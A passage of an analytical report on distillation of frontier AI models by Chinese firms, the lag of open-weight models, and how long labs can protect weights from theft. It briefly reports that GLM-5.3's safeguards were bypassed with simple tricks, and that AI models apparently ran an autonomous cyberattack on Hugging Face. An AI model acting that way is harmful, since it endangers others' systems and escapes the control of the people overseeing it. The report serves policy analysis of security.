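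### Anthropic's accusations

The 24-hour switch comes from *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), in which Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Company | Exchanges | What it was after, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies that avoid censored topics |
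| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, tool use, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding and tool use by AI agents |

Besides collecting answers to copy, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers, and those grades can serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. Other campaigns can use a model to invent thousands of practice tasks.

Judging by the number of exchanges, MiniMax seems to have copied far more than DeepSeek. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens, or 7,700 per exchange. If DeepSeek's exchanges were equally long, it collected just over 1 billion, well short of the 4 billion that can be enough to distil R1. Copying from Anthropic's models was therefore probably a small part of DeepSeek's training, unless DeepSeek ran other campaigns that Anthropic missed.

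Anthropic said it had high confidence in all three accusations. It traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The MiniMax case is probably the strongest, because Anthropic noticed the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and could compare the timing with MiniMax's public plans.

Outsiders can't check any of this without Anthropic's records, and Anthropic has an interest in the outcome. It supports American limits on chip exports to China and argues that Chinese progress would look less impressive without distillation. But OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek and others in a memo to Congress that month, according to written testimony by Yusuf Mahmood.

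### The September advisory

On 8 September 2026, the US government accused the same three companies as Anthropic had, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu AI). In a joint advisory on distillation, the NSA, the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI (2026) said the six companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

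The agencies say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026 and K3 on 16 July, so Moonshot had about five weeks to collect the answers and train on them. That is possible if it used them only in the last stages of training. MiniMax allegedly also used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, to write and check its own software. This would have helped MiniMax's engineers directly, whether or not they trained a model on the results.

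The section on DeepSeek contains a mistake or at least a confusing shortcut. It lists 12 American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But the list includes GPT-5, which Epoch AI dates to August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it dates to the end of September. None of the Claude models listed existed when DeepSeek first released R1 in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, which DeepSeek kept updating. As written, though, the list can't explain how the original R1 caught up with OpenAI's o1.

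The agencies also call distillation the core of these companies' development and "not merely a supplement", but they published no figures to support this, such as the share of each company's training data that came from American models. The advisory is good evidence that the campaigns took place, but much weaker evidence of how much they mattered.

Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, made an earlier version of the charge in an April memo. He wrote that foreign distillation campaigns produce models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Chinese embassy called the White House's claims "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. The six companies don't appear to have published a detailed reply to the evidence against them.

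### What does a rival save?

DeepSeek's own experiment shows most clearly what distillation can do. The company trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on answers from R1. The table shows the models' scores, taken from Epoch AI, on two sets of mathematics problems, AIME and MATH, and on GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions.

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
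|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student still did well on MATH, but on GPQA it scored only about nine points above the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. Anyone who tested it only on MATH would think it had gained nearly all of R1's ability.

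The estimated saving varies just as much. Distillation reduced the computing power needed for the main stage of training several times over on GPQA and at least a hundredfold on MATH. Epoch AI therefore looked at broader sets of tests. Olmo 3, an open-weight model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one of the techniques used to train it, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving.

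OpenAI's small models support the same conclusion. Judging by their speed, they probably have several times fewer parameters than the large models behind them, yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56 per cent of the time in head-to-head comparisons. That figure probably understates the difference in capability. Epoch AI scores GPT-5 mini at 145.6 and GPT-5 at 150.0 on its Epoch Capabilities Index, a difference of more than half the average gap between open-weight and closed models in early 2026.

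Epoch AI guesses from this patchy evidence, with low confidence, that distillation shrinks a tenfold gap in computing power several-fold but doesn't close it. A student model that has learned to do well on particular tests may do worse elsewhere, especially on tasks that require recalling many facts. Reasoning across many kinds of task also seems to require reinforcement learning, so a distiller still has to build the practice tasks and pay for the training.

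This estimate covers only the student's costs and excludes the cost of training the teacher, which someone else had to pay before the student could learn from it. The three agencies point out that DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million leaves out what it spent on collecting data.

### Can a developer stop it?

A developer has to find the distillers among its customers, and distillers need surprisingly few answers. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) gives industry traffic figures that imply OpenAI's API was handling about 20 trillion tokens a day at the end of March. The 4 billion tokens needed to distil R1 equal about 17 seconds of that traffic, and MiniMax's 100 billion equal about seven minutes.

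Distillers' requests look different from most customers'. Anthropic describes tens of thousands of variations on one prompt, all aimed at the same narrow skill. It has built software to detect such patterns, tightened checks on some kinds of accounts, and begun sharing information with other laboratories.

The agencies recommend all this, and also that developers subtly alter the answers when they suspect distillation. A student model trained on the altered answers would learn less, but a customer wrongly suspected of distillation would also get worse answers and might never find out why. Developers could use this method safely only if they very rarely made that mistake, and distillers have a strong incentive to look like ordinary customers.

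### How far behind are open-weight models?

If distillation and other kinds of copying work well, open-weight models should stay close behind closed ones. Analysts measure the distance by taking an open-weight model's score and finding when a closed model first did as well:

lag = release date of the open-weight model − release date of the first closed model with that score

At Epoch AI, Edwards and Emberson (2026) applied this idea to general ability in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, and Barry applied it to hacking skill in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Britain's AI Security Institute ran its own hacking tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The newest estimate is from Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* Another independent analysis compared models on 17 benchmarks,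 eight of which have questions that aren't public.

| Estimate | Date | What the models did | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Emberson | May 2026 | Many benchmarks combined | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking tasks and simulated attacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Several hacking benchmarks combined | 6 to 7 months |
| Independent analysis | 2026 | Nine public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
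| Independent analysis | 2026 | Eight private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | A general index | 93 days for the best open-weight model |

The same analysts produced the figures for public and private benchmarks using the same method, so the difference between them needs explaining. The analysts set a series of score thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and measured how long after a closed model first crossed each threshold an open-weight model did. R1, for example, crossed several thresholds 4.3 months after an early version of o1.

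Developers can train on public benchmark questions, deliberately or by accident, which probably makes open-weight models look better than they are. Private benchmarks prevent most of this, but they can also exaggerate how far open-weight models lag. To keep their questions secret, testers often access Chinese models through other companies' servers, which sometimes run them badly. OpenAI also had access to part of one private benchmark, which could have raised its models' scores.

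Epoch AI's four-month average is harder to explain. Edwards and Emberson put the average gap at 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, but OpenAI took eight and a half months to get from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026, and Gemini 3 Pro had scored higher five months earlier.

Uncertainty in the scores may explain some of the discrepancy. The plausible range for K2.6 runs from 148 to 159, which includes nearly every leading closed model of the time. An analyst who counts a statistical tie as catching up will get a much shorter lag than one who compares the central estimates. Four months is therefore probably at the low end for that period. Epoch AI had estimated three months in October 2025, so the gap showed no sign of closing.

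Raschka's 93-day lag is for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo was 177 days behind on the same measure, so the overall lag of open-weight models can depend on one company's latest release. The measured lag also depends on the choice of tests. Cloutier and colleagues warn against using one fixed set of benchmarks for several years, because every benchmark belongs to a particular era. Once the leaders are close to a perfect score, a follower can catch up on the test while falling further behind on harder work.

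### The gap in hacking skill

AISI's two kinds of test gave different estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. On 70 short tasks, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got about as far as a closed model released nearly seven months before it. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations, but open-weight models may well fall furthest behind on long tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a very different skill, reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

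For models released from January to September 2025, AISI had found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by 6 to 10 months in hacking skill, so open-weight models seemed to be catching up. But two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made a large jump in April 2026, and AISI warned that it couldn't predict from its result whether open-weight models would follow.

In July, Moonshot's newest model, Kimi K3, still trailed the best American models in tests by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 got to step 17 of the network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. In another test, the models had to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The best American models took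 full control in 20 cases on average, and K3 in none.

By the end of September the gap had narrowed again. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that Z.AI's next model, GLM-5.3, could build complete, sophisticated attacks by itself. Five months earlier, Anthropic had announced that Mythos Preview was the first model able to do this. Simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts, so the ability had spread without the restrictions Anthropic had placed on it.

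The two models can do the same kind of thing, but they may not be equally good at it. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, compared GLM-5.3 with the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Six to seven months before late October is March or April, around the time of Mythos Preview. If they meant six to seven months before GLM-5.3's release, the comparison is with older and weaker models.

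Distillation alone can't explain both K3's weakness at hacking and GLM-5.3's strength. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be why K3 was weak. This could be true, because closed models often refuse to help with attacks and so provide few examples to learn from. But the American agencies accuse Z.AI of distillation too, and its GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model at hacking.

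### What the lag can't show

An open-weight model's score doesn't show how its developer caught up. The developer may have distilled a closed model, hired someone who knew the method, copied the method from a published paper or invented its own. The lag behind closed models reflects all of these, along with the developer's computing power.

A simple example shows why they are hard to separate. Suppose the leaders' effective computing power, which combines more hardware with better methods, grows tenfold a year. Then

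lag in months = 12 × log₁₀(leader's effective computing power ÷ follower's)

A follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power would be 12 months behind. If distillation made its computing power go three times as far, it would be about six months behind. But a follower with a third of the leader's computing power and no distillation would also be about six months behind. The growth rate behind these figures is invented, but the two followers would be about equally far behind at any other rate. To tell them apart, an analyst would need to know how much computing power and distilled data each one used, and companies rarely publish either.

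The lag also covers only gaps that an open-weight model has already closed. The gap on the Chrome flaws was still open in July, so it couldn't yet count towards any average. Leaving out such gaps, like leaving out secrets that people are still keeping, makes closed models' leads look shorter than they are. The independent analysts partly avoid this problem by dating each gap by when it closed, which lets them compare past and present fairly. They found that the lag was shortest around R1's release and had grown since. But their method can't predict how long the current lead will last.

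The measured lag also depends on what companies choose to publish. Epoch AI noted in April that Meta and Alibaba seemed to be moving towards keeping their best models closed, although Meta then said it would eventually publish versions of its next ones. If every Chinese company stopped publishing weights, the measured lag would grow each month, even if their engineers were catching up. A government that had stolen a model wouldn't publish it, so the theft wouldn't affect the measured lag.

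Finally, these comparisons mostly use released models, and laboratories have better ones that they haven't released. If a closed laboratory uses a model internally for four months before releasing it, and an open-weight developer does so for one month, the true lag is three months longer than the measured one. The difference matters most for models that laboratories consider dangerous, because they are likely to hold those back longest. Holding a model back also stops rivals from distilling it. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations that defend important software, which kept it from most would-be distillers but also from most paying customers.

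## How long could a frontier lead be contained?

An AI company can probably keep a frontier capability to itself for months, but not years. Rivals usually catch up through their own research, copied methods or distillation before theft becomes likely, so even a fairly high risk of theft shortens a typical lead only slightly. Theft would matter much more if leads grew longer or if the stolen model could do AI research by itself.

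### How twelve techniques spread

Older techniques mostly took years to leak, and then at least another year to copy. Both times in the table start from each technique's first use, as far as that date is known.

| Technique and recipient | What carried it | Time to first escape | Time to working copy | What held the recipient back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinning jenny, America | An immigrant's knowledge | About 10 years | About 11 years | Little, once he had arrived |
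| Water frame, America | Slater's memory | Up to 20 years | About 21 years | Nobody there could build one; war |
| Spinning mule, America | A smuggled machine | 4 to 8 years | More than 8 years | Nobody could assemble it |
| Power loom, America | A visitor's observations | About 25 years | About 29 years | The first looms barely worked |
| Cristallo glass, Antwerp | Probably migrant glassmakers | Unknown | About 100 years | Few outsiders had the skill |
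| Meissen porcelain, Vienna | Two recruited workers | 9 years | 11 years | Each worker knew only part of it |
| Plutonium bomb, Soviet Union | Spies' documents | Before first use | 4 years | Fissile material |
| TEA laser, Britain | Visits and telephone calls | 2 years, by announcement | At most 3.5 years | Details missing from the articles |
| B-29 bomber, Soviet Union | Three interned aircraft | Under 2 months | About 3 years | Different materials and factories |
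| American industrial products, around 1980 | Staff, contacts and the products themselves | About 1 year | About 3 years | Cost of development |
| o1's reasoning method, DeepSeek | OpenAI's announcement | 10 months or more, by announcement | 14 months or more | Secret training details |
| LLaMA, general public | The weight file | About 1 week | 8 days | Almost nothing |

The LLaMA figures count from when Meta began taking requests for access to the model, which it had already used internally. The cases here are mostly famous ones, apart from the industrial products, so ordinary secrets probably last longer.

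Before AI, a leaked secret usually still took time to copy, which gave its owner some protection. Vienna needed two years to make porcelain after recruiting its first worker from Meissen. Tupolev needed nearly three to copy the B-29, and the Soviet bomb came four years after Fuchs handed over his diagram. The first working copy of LLaMA came about a day after the leak.

### Four routes to the same capability

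A rival can gain a frontier capability by stealing the weights, copying the training recipe, distilling the model or doing its own research. Any one of these is enough, so the fastest sets the date:

containment window = min(T_theft, T_recipe, T_distillation, T_research)

The atomic bomb was different because it required both a design and fissile material, so the United States could delay a rival by controlling uranium alone. A company that guards only its weights leaves three routes open to rivals.

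If the routes are independent and each has a constant rate, the rates add:

λ = λ_theft + λ_recipe + λ_distillation + λ_research

average window = 1 ÷ λ

Nobody knows the theft rate. If, for illustration, it is 10 or 30 per cent a year (λ_theft = 0.1 or 0.3), the chance of a theft during a four-month lead is about 3 per cent at the lower rate and 10 per cent at the higher one. But a laboratory that stays ahead for three years by introducing a new model every four months has nine models to protect. The chance that somebody steals at least one is 26 per cent at the lower rate and 59 per cent at the higher one.

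If a thief steals one of the nine models, it will soon be out of date. But the nine risks aren't really separate, because a hacker or disloyal employee who goes undetected can take each new model as it appears.

### When does theft matter?

Suppose rivals need four months on average to catch up without stealing the weights. Their three other routes then have a combined rate of 3 a year, ten times the higher theft rate, so theft ends only one lead in 11. Perfect security would extend the average lead from 3.6 months to 4, a gain of about 11 days.

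| Average lead without theft | Average window, 10% theft rate | Average window, 30% theft rate | Leads ended by theft, 30% theft rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3.9 months | 3.6 months | 9% |
| 1 year | 10.9 months | 9.2 months | 23% |
| 2 years | 20 months | 15 months | 38% |

At the higher rate, theft cuts about 25 times as much time from a two-year lead as from a four-month lead, although the two-year lead is only six times as long.

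Constant rates describe research poorly, since a rival can't train a frontier model in a week however lucky it is. But this has little effect on the estimate. If the other routes always took exactly four months, theft at the higher rate would still leave an average window of 3.8 months. The assumption that the routes are independent is more doubtful, because a government that makes AI a priority will probably steal, recruit and spend more at once, and a company that blocks distillation makes theft more attractive.

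The calculation also leaves out any research that a stolen model could do for its thief. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay on the future of AI, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner described the theft of an automated AI researcher as the scenario that worried him most. He wrote that China could use it to automate its own research, and "any lead the US had would vanish".

This is probably too strong, because the thief would also need computing power. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts America's computing advantage over China at about nine to one. Cotra's formula gives research labour and computing power equal weight, so after a theft China would improve its methods only a third as fast as the United States, even with equally good human researchers. If AI models did all the research, China could also run only a ninth as many of them, and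 it would progress a ninth as fast. The theft would close the gap immediately, but the gap would then reopen.

But the nine-to-one figure covers whole countries. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its computing power while American companies can't. If four American companies had equal shares, each would have only a little over twice as much as a pooled Chinese project. With a gap that small, a stolen research model could keep China close for a long time.

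### Have the forecasts of theft come true?

Aschenbrenner predicted in June 2024 that American AI labs would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. He worried more about methods than weights at that stage because he thought a stolen GPT-4 would do little for China without knowledge of how it was made.

The 24 months in Aschenbrenner's prediction have passed, and outsiders can't tell whether he was right. No public evidence shows that China stole a decisive method in that time. Linwei Ding's uploads from Google ended in 2023, before that period began. DeepSeek matched o1 within four months, which looks like what Aschenbrenner feared, but it had published its own reinforcement-learning technique before o1 came out.

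His prediction about the size of the American lead is easier to check. He expected American laboratories to be years ahead if they kept their secrets, and open models to fall much further behind. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), a forum post written with substantial help from Claude, calls this his one clear miss, because the best open models were only three to six months behind. Its author would change the grade if the gap exceeded about 18 months for two model generations in a row. A commenter objected that open models were still far behind and that investors clearly believed in the closed companies' advantage.

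A defender of Aschenbrenner could answer that the gap stayed small because the secrets leaked. That might be true, but it makes the forecast very hard to refute, since the defender could attribute a small gap to leaks and a large one to secrecy.

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) supports *AI 2027*, a detailed fictional scenario of AI progress. It predicted that the leading American company would reach level 3 for protecting weights by December 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly at or just below that level, so the prediction was about right or slightly optimistic. Dean's levels are somewhat stricter than RAND's, because a company must have a 95 per cent chance of defeating an attempt to steal the weights within two months.

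Dean also expected China to start merging its AI companies into one national project around mid-2026. That doesn't seem to have happened, as Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.AI still compete with one another.

In the AI 2027 scenario, the main theft comes in early 2027, when China is about six months behind and steals the best American model. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. If the theft were delayed in proportion, it would come in early 2028. But that grading dates from February 2026, before METR found that Anthropic's progress had sped up.

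The same review found that the top American companies were at most two months apart, whereas the scenario had put the leader's rivals three to nine months behind. A company's containment window may therefore be much shorter than its country's, because another American company will usually catch up before any foreign one does.

The number of spies in the forecast is very uncertain. Dean assumed that about 2,000 employees of the leading company would have access to important secrets by the end of 2026, and that 20 of them would be leaking to China. Quist's estimate of one betrayal per 100,000 people with a security clearance would give 0.02 spies among those employees, a thousand times fewer. Dean's figure roughly follows the share of spies among the Manhattan Project's most important staff, while Quist's covers everyone with a clearance, including people whose work no foreign government wanted.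 AI researchers are surely more like the Manhattan Project's staff, but the project had one of the most famous leaks in history, so its share of spies may be unusually high.

### What polls and prediction markets add

Dean reports a poll of 27 people at an AI security workshop in Berkeley in November 2024. Twenty-one of them (78 per cent) agreed that a state would "most likely" steal frontier weights from an American company before 2030. The 78 per cent is the share who thought theft more likely than not, rather than the probability they gave it. Their view implies a rate of at least 0.14 a year, a figure between the two illustrative rates. People who attend such a workshop are probably more worried than most.

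Two years without a publicly confirmed theft do little to settle the rate. In another poll, ten participants gave an average chance of 47 per cent that the American government would discover a theft of weights in 2027 within a month. If 47 per cent of thefts became public, the chance of two years with no known theft would be

exp(−λ_theft × 0.47 × 2)

That is 91 per cent at the lower theft rate and 75 per cent at the higher one. The lack of reported thefts is therefore only slight evidence for the lower rate, and weaker still if governments keep some of the thefts they discover secret.

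Prediction sites have given little warning so far. Forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the weights of the 175B parameter model be made publicly available* (2022) gave a median 1 per cent chance that Meta's OPT-175B would leak by the start of 2023, and it didn't. LLaMA, another Meta model offered only to approved users, leaked two months after that deadline. Mantic's *Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed with stealing weights* shows a 50 per cent chance by 2030, but the market has had so little trading that the figure is almost meaningless.

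State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) predicts that an AI-led cyberattack will steal the complete weights of a closed frontier model. The report's predictions have been fully correct in 33 of 69 graded cases since 2018, and in only two of ten in the latest round. The report gives no probabilities and can count a theft only if someone reveals it.

### What are a few months worth?

Most defenders of containment now promise delay rather than permanent secrecy. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* says that if a similar open model appears months later, locking down the laboratories "buys time, not denial". Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that this time is valuable. If closed models are about six months ahead and their developers can control them, the closed models can be used to warn people about dangerous open models and help prepare defences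 before those arrive.

A six-month lead is long enough to put some defences in place but not others. ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) reports that unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI had found flaws in some of the mathematical problems that encryption relies on. The companies told the American government and plan to move their own systems to newer encryption by the middle of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned. American and British authorities are aiming for the start of 2031. By the time a rival six months behind caught up, the two companies would be nearly finished, but many other organisations would still be exposed.

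The case also shows that a company can achieve little by keeping quiet on its own. The two companies made their discoveries separately, so if one had told nobody, the other would still have found similar weaknesses.

A lead could also give a company time to make its own models safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower capabilities progress so that work on preventing harm can keep up. A company or country that is ahead can slow down without losing its place, at least until it has used up its lead. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) replied that making the risk very small would take many years and that America's lead over China is much shorter than that. On this view, better security can't replace an agreement with China.

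Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, argues that American AI companies should stop pushing the frontier until they can keep out state hackers. The companies often say they must race to stay ahead of China, but if China can steal the result, racing gives away the lead that was supposed to give them time to be careful. This argument is persuasive for a model that can do research alone, but weaker for ordinary models, because rivals would soon catch up with those anyway.

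In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argued that slowing research by 10 per cent for security could hurt one company but benefit the country, since America would be better off keeping 90 per cent of its progress than having all of it stolen. But theft isn't certain, and it doesn't erase all progress. If a 10 per cent slowdown cut the theft rate from 0.3 to 0.1, it would save more lead than it lost only if a theft would erase more than about seven months of lead. Leaving aside the harm a thief could do with the model, the slowdown isn't worthwhile for a four-month lead but clearly is for a two-year one.

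### The costs of secrecy

Secrecy can slow down the company that uses it, as the Defense Science Board warned in 1970, because researchers can't build on work they aren't allowed to see. It could also hide dangers. Dean expects the leading company to cut access to its latest methods from 2,000 employees to 100 during 2027. Spies would have fewer people to recruit, but fewer people could notice a problem and object.

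Outsiders sometimes notice problems first. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems. According to Hiscott and Hendrycks, OpenAI did not reveal until days later that its own models had carried it out. If the target had been a less careful company, the public might have learned of the attack much later or not at all.

A company can be open about a model's risks without publishing its weights. It can let outside evaluators test the model and publish what they find, or report an incident without explaining how the model works. Aschenbrenner thought perhaps only dozens of people at a laboratory need to know the details of a breakthrough, even if many more need the general idea. If so, a laboratory could keep a small amount of information strictly secret and be open about most of the rest.

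Even a short announcement gives rivals useful information, though. The Smyth Report showed the Soviets which routes to a bomb had worked. Anthropic and OpenAI withheld the details of the encryption flaws, but other laboratories now know that a good enough model can find them. The companies had a strong reason to announce the flaws, since they wanted everyone else to upgrade too.

### Would controlling chips work better?

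Controls on computing power can work even after know-how has leaked. Amodei wrote that DeepSeek's releases in January 2025 made export controls on chips "even more existentially important", as ChinaTalk quotes him. If Chinese engineers are as good as American ones, computing power is one of the few advantages the United States has left.

A shortage of chips also limits what a thief can do with stolen weights. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a country like Russia couldn't make money by selling access to a stolen model, because it lacks the hardware to match OpenAI's prices. But a spy agency or a hacking group would need fewer chips, because it wouldn't have to serve millions of customers.

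Chip controls lose some of their effect as methods improve. At the rate of improvement RAND cites, a country with a ninth of the leader's computing power could reach a given capability about 25 months later, even if it never got another chip. China's real lag is much shorter because no single American company has all of America's computing power, Chinese companies keep adding chips, and some of those companies distil American models.

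Smuggling is the main evidence against relying on chip controls. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle estimate. Running a model as large as Kimi K3 takes about 32 older chips, so 140,000 of them could run more than 4,000 copies. That many chips wouldn't match the leading American laboratories in training, but they would be plenty for a state to use a stolen model for hacking.

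That estimate is so wide because little is known about the trade. As with the smuggled textile machines, export controls probably make chips scarcer and more expensive without cutting off the supply. Governments also change their policies. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, although American prosecutors had just announced a case against people accused of smuggling the same chip.

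Chip controls are better at slowing a rival's research than at preventing the misuse of a stolen model, because a thief needs few chips to use the model. Preventing that misuse therefore requires securing the weights.

### Where the historical comparison misleads

The four British textile machines had a leak rate of about 0.07 a year. The same rate for model weights would imply a 2 per cent chance of theft during a four-month lead, but there are good reasons to distrust that estimate.

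Nobody can reverse a leak of model weights once copies have spread, because copying a file takes almost no effort. Meta had no way to get LLaMA's weights back after they leaked, whereas the spinning mule smuggled to Philadelphia was sent back to England.

Thieves also no longer have to travel. Holker risked prison by going to England to recruit workers, and most of the Stasi's sources had to work in the West. A hacker can attack several laboratories from home, fail, and try again the next day, so the historical rate of leaks is probably too low an estimate for model weights. But a huge file is easier to detect on its way out than what Slater had memorised.

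Methods are much easier to take remotely than weights because they involve far less data. Dean compares one kilobyte of important secrets a month with two terabytes of weights and calls the first about a million times smaller, but it is actually two billion times smaller.

Obsolescence helps the originator. Lowell's power loom was still worth building 29 years after Cartwright's, whereas a frontier model falls clearly behind within months. If a laboratory could keep each model's weights secret for as long as Meissen kept porcelain secret, few competitors would want them for nearly all of that time.

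States can now enforce controls much faster, at least against companies they can reach. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two newest frontier models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. A government that can order a handful of companies to do this has far more control than the Board of Trade had over hundreds of workshops.

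But states have also become better at stealing. The Stasi had about 260 full-time staff working on science and technology in 1988, while the most capable attacker RAND considers has 1,000 people and up to $1 billion for a single operation. Aschenbrenner quotes an unnamed security expert who thought China could probably steal the weights of a human-level AI if that were its top priority, even if a private company had made an all-out effort to protect them. The expert thought only something like a government project could bring the chance of theft below 10 per cent.
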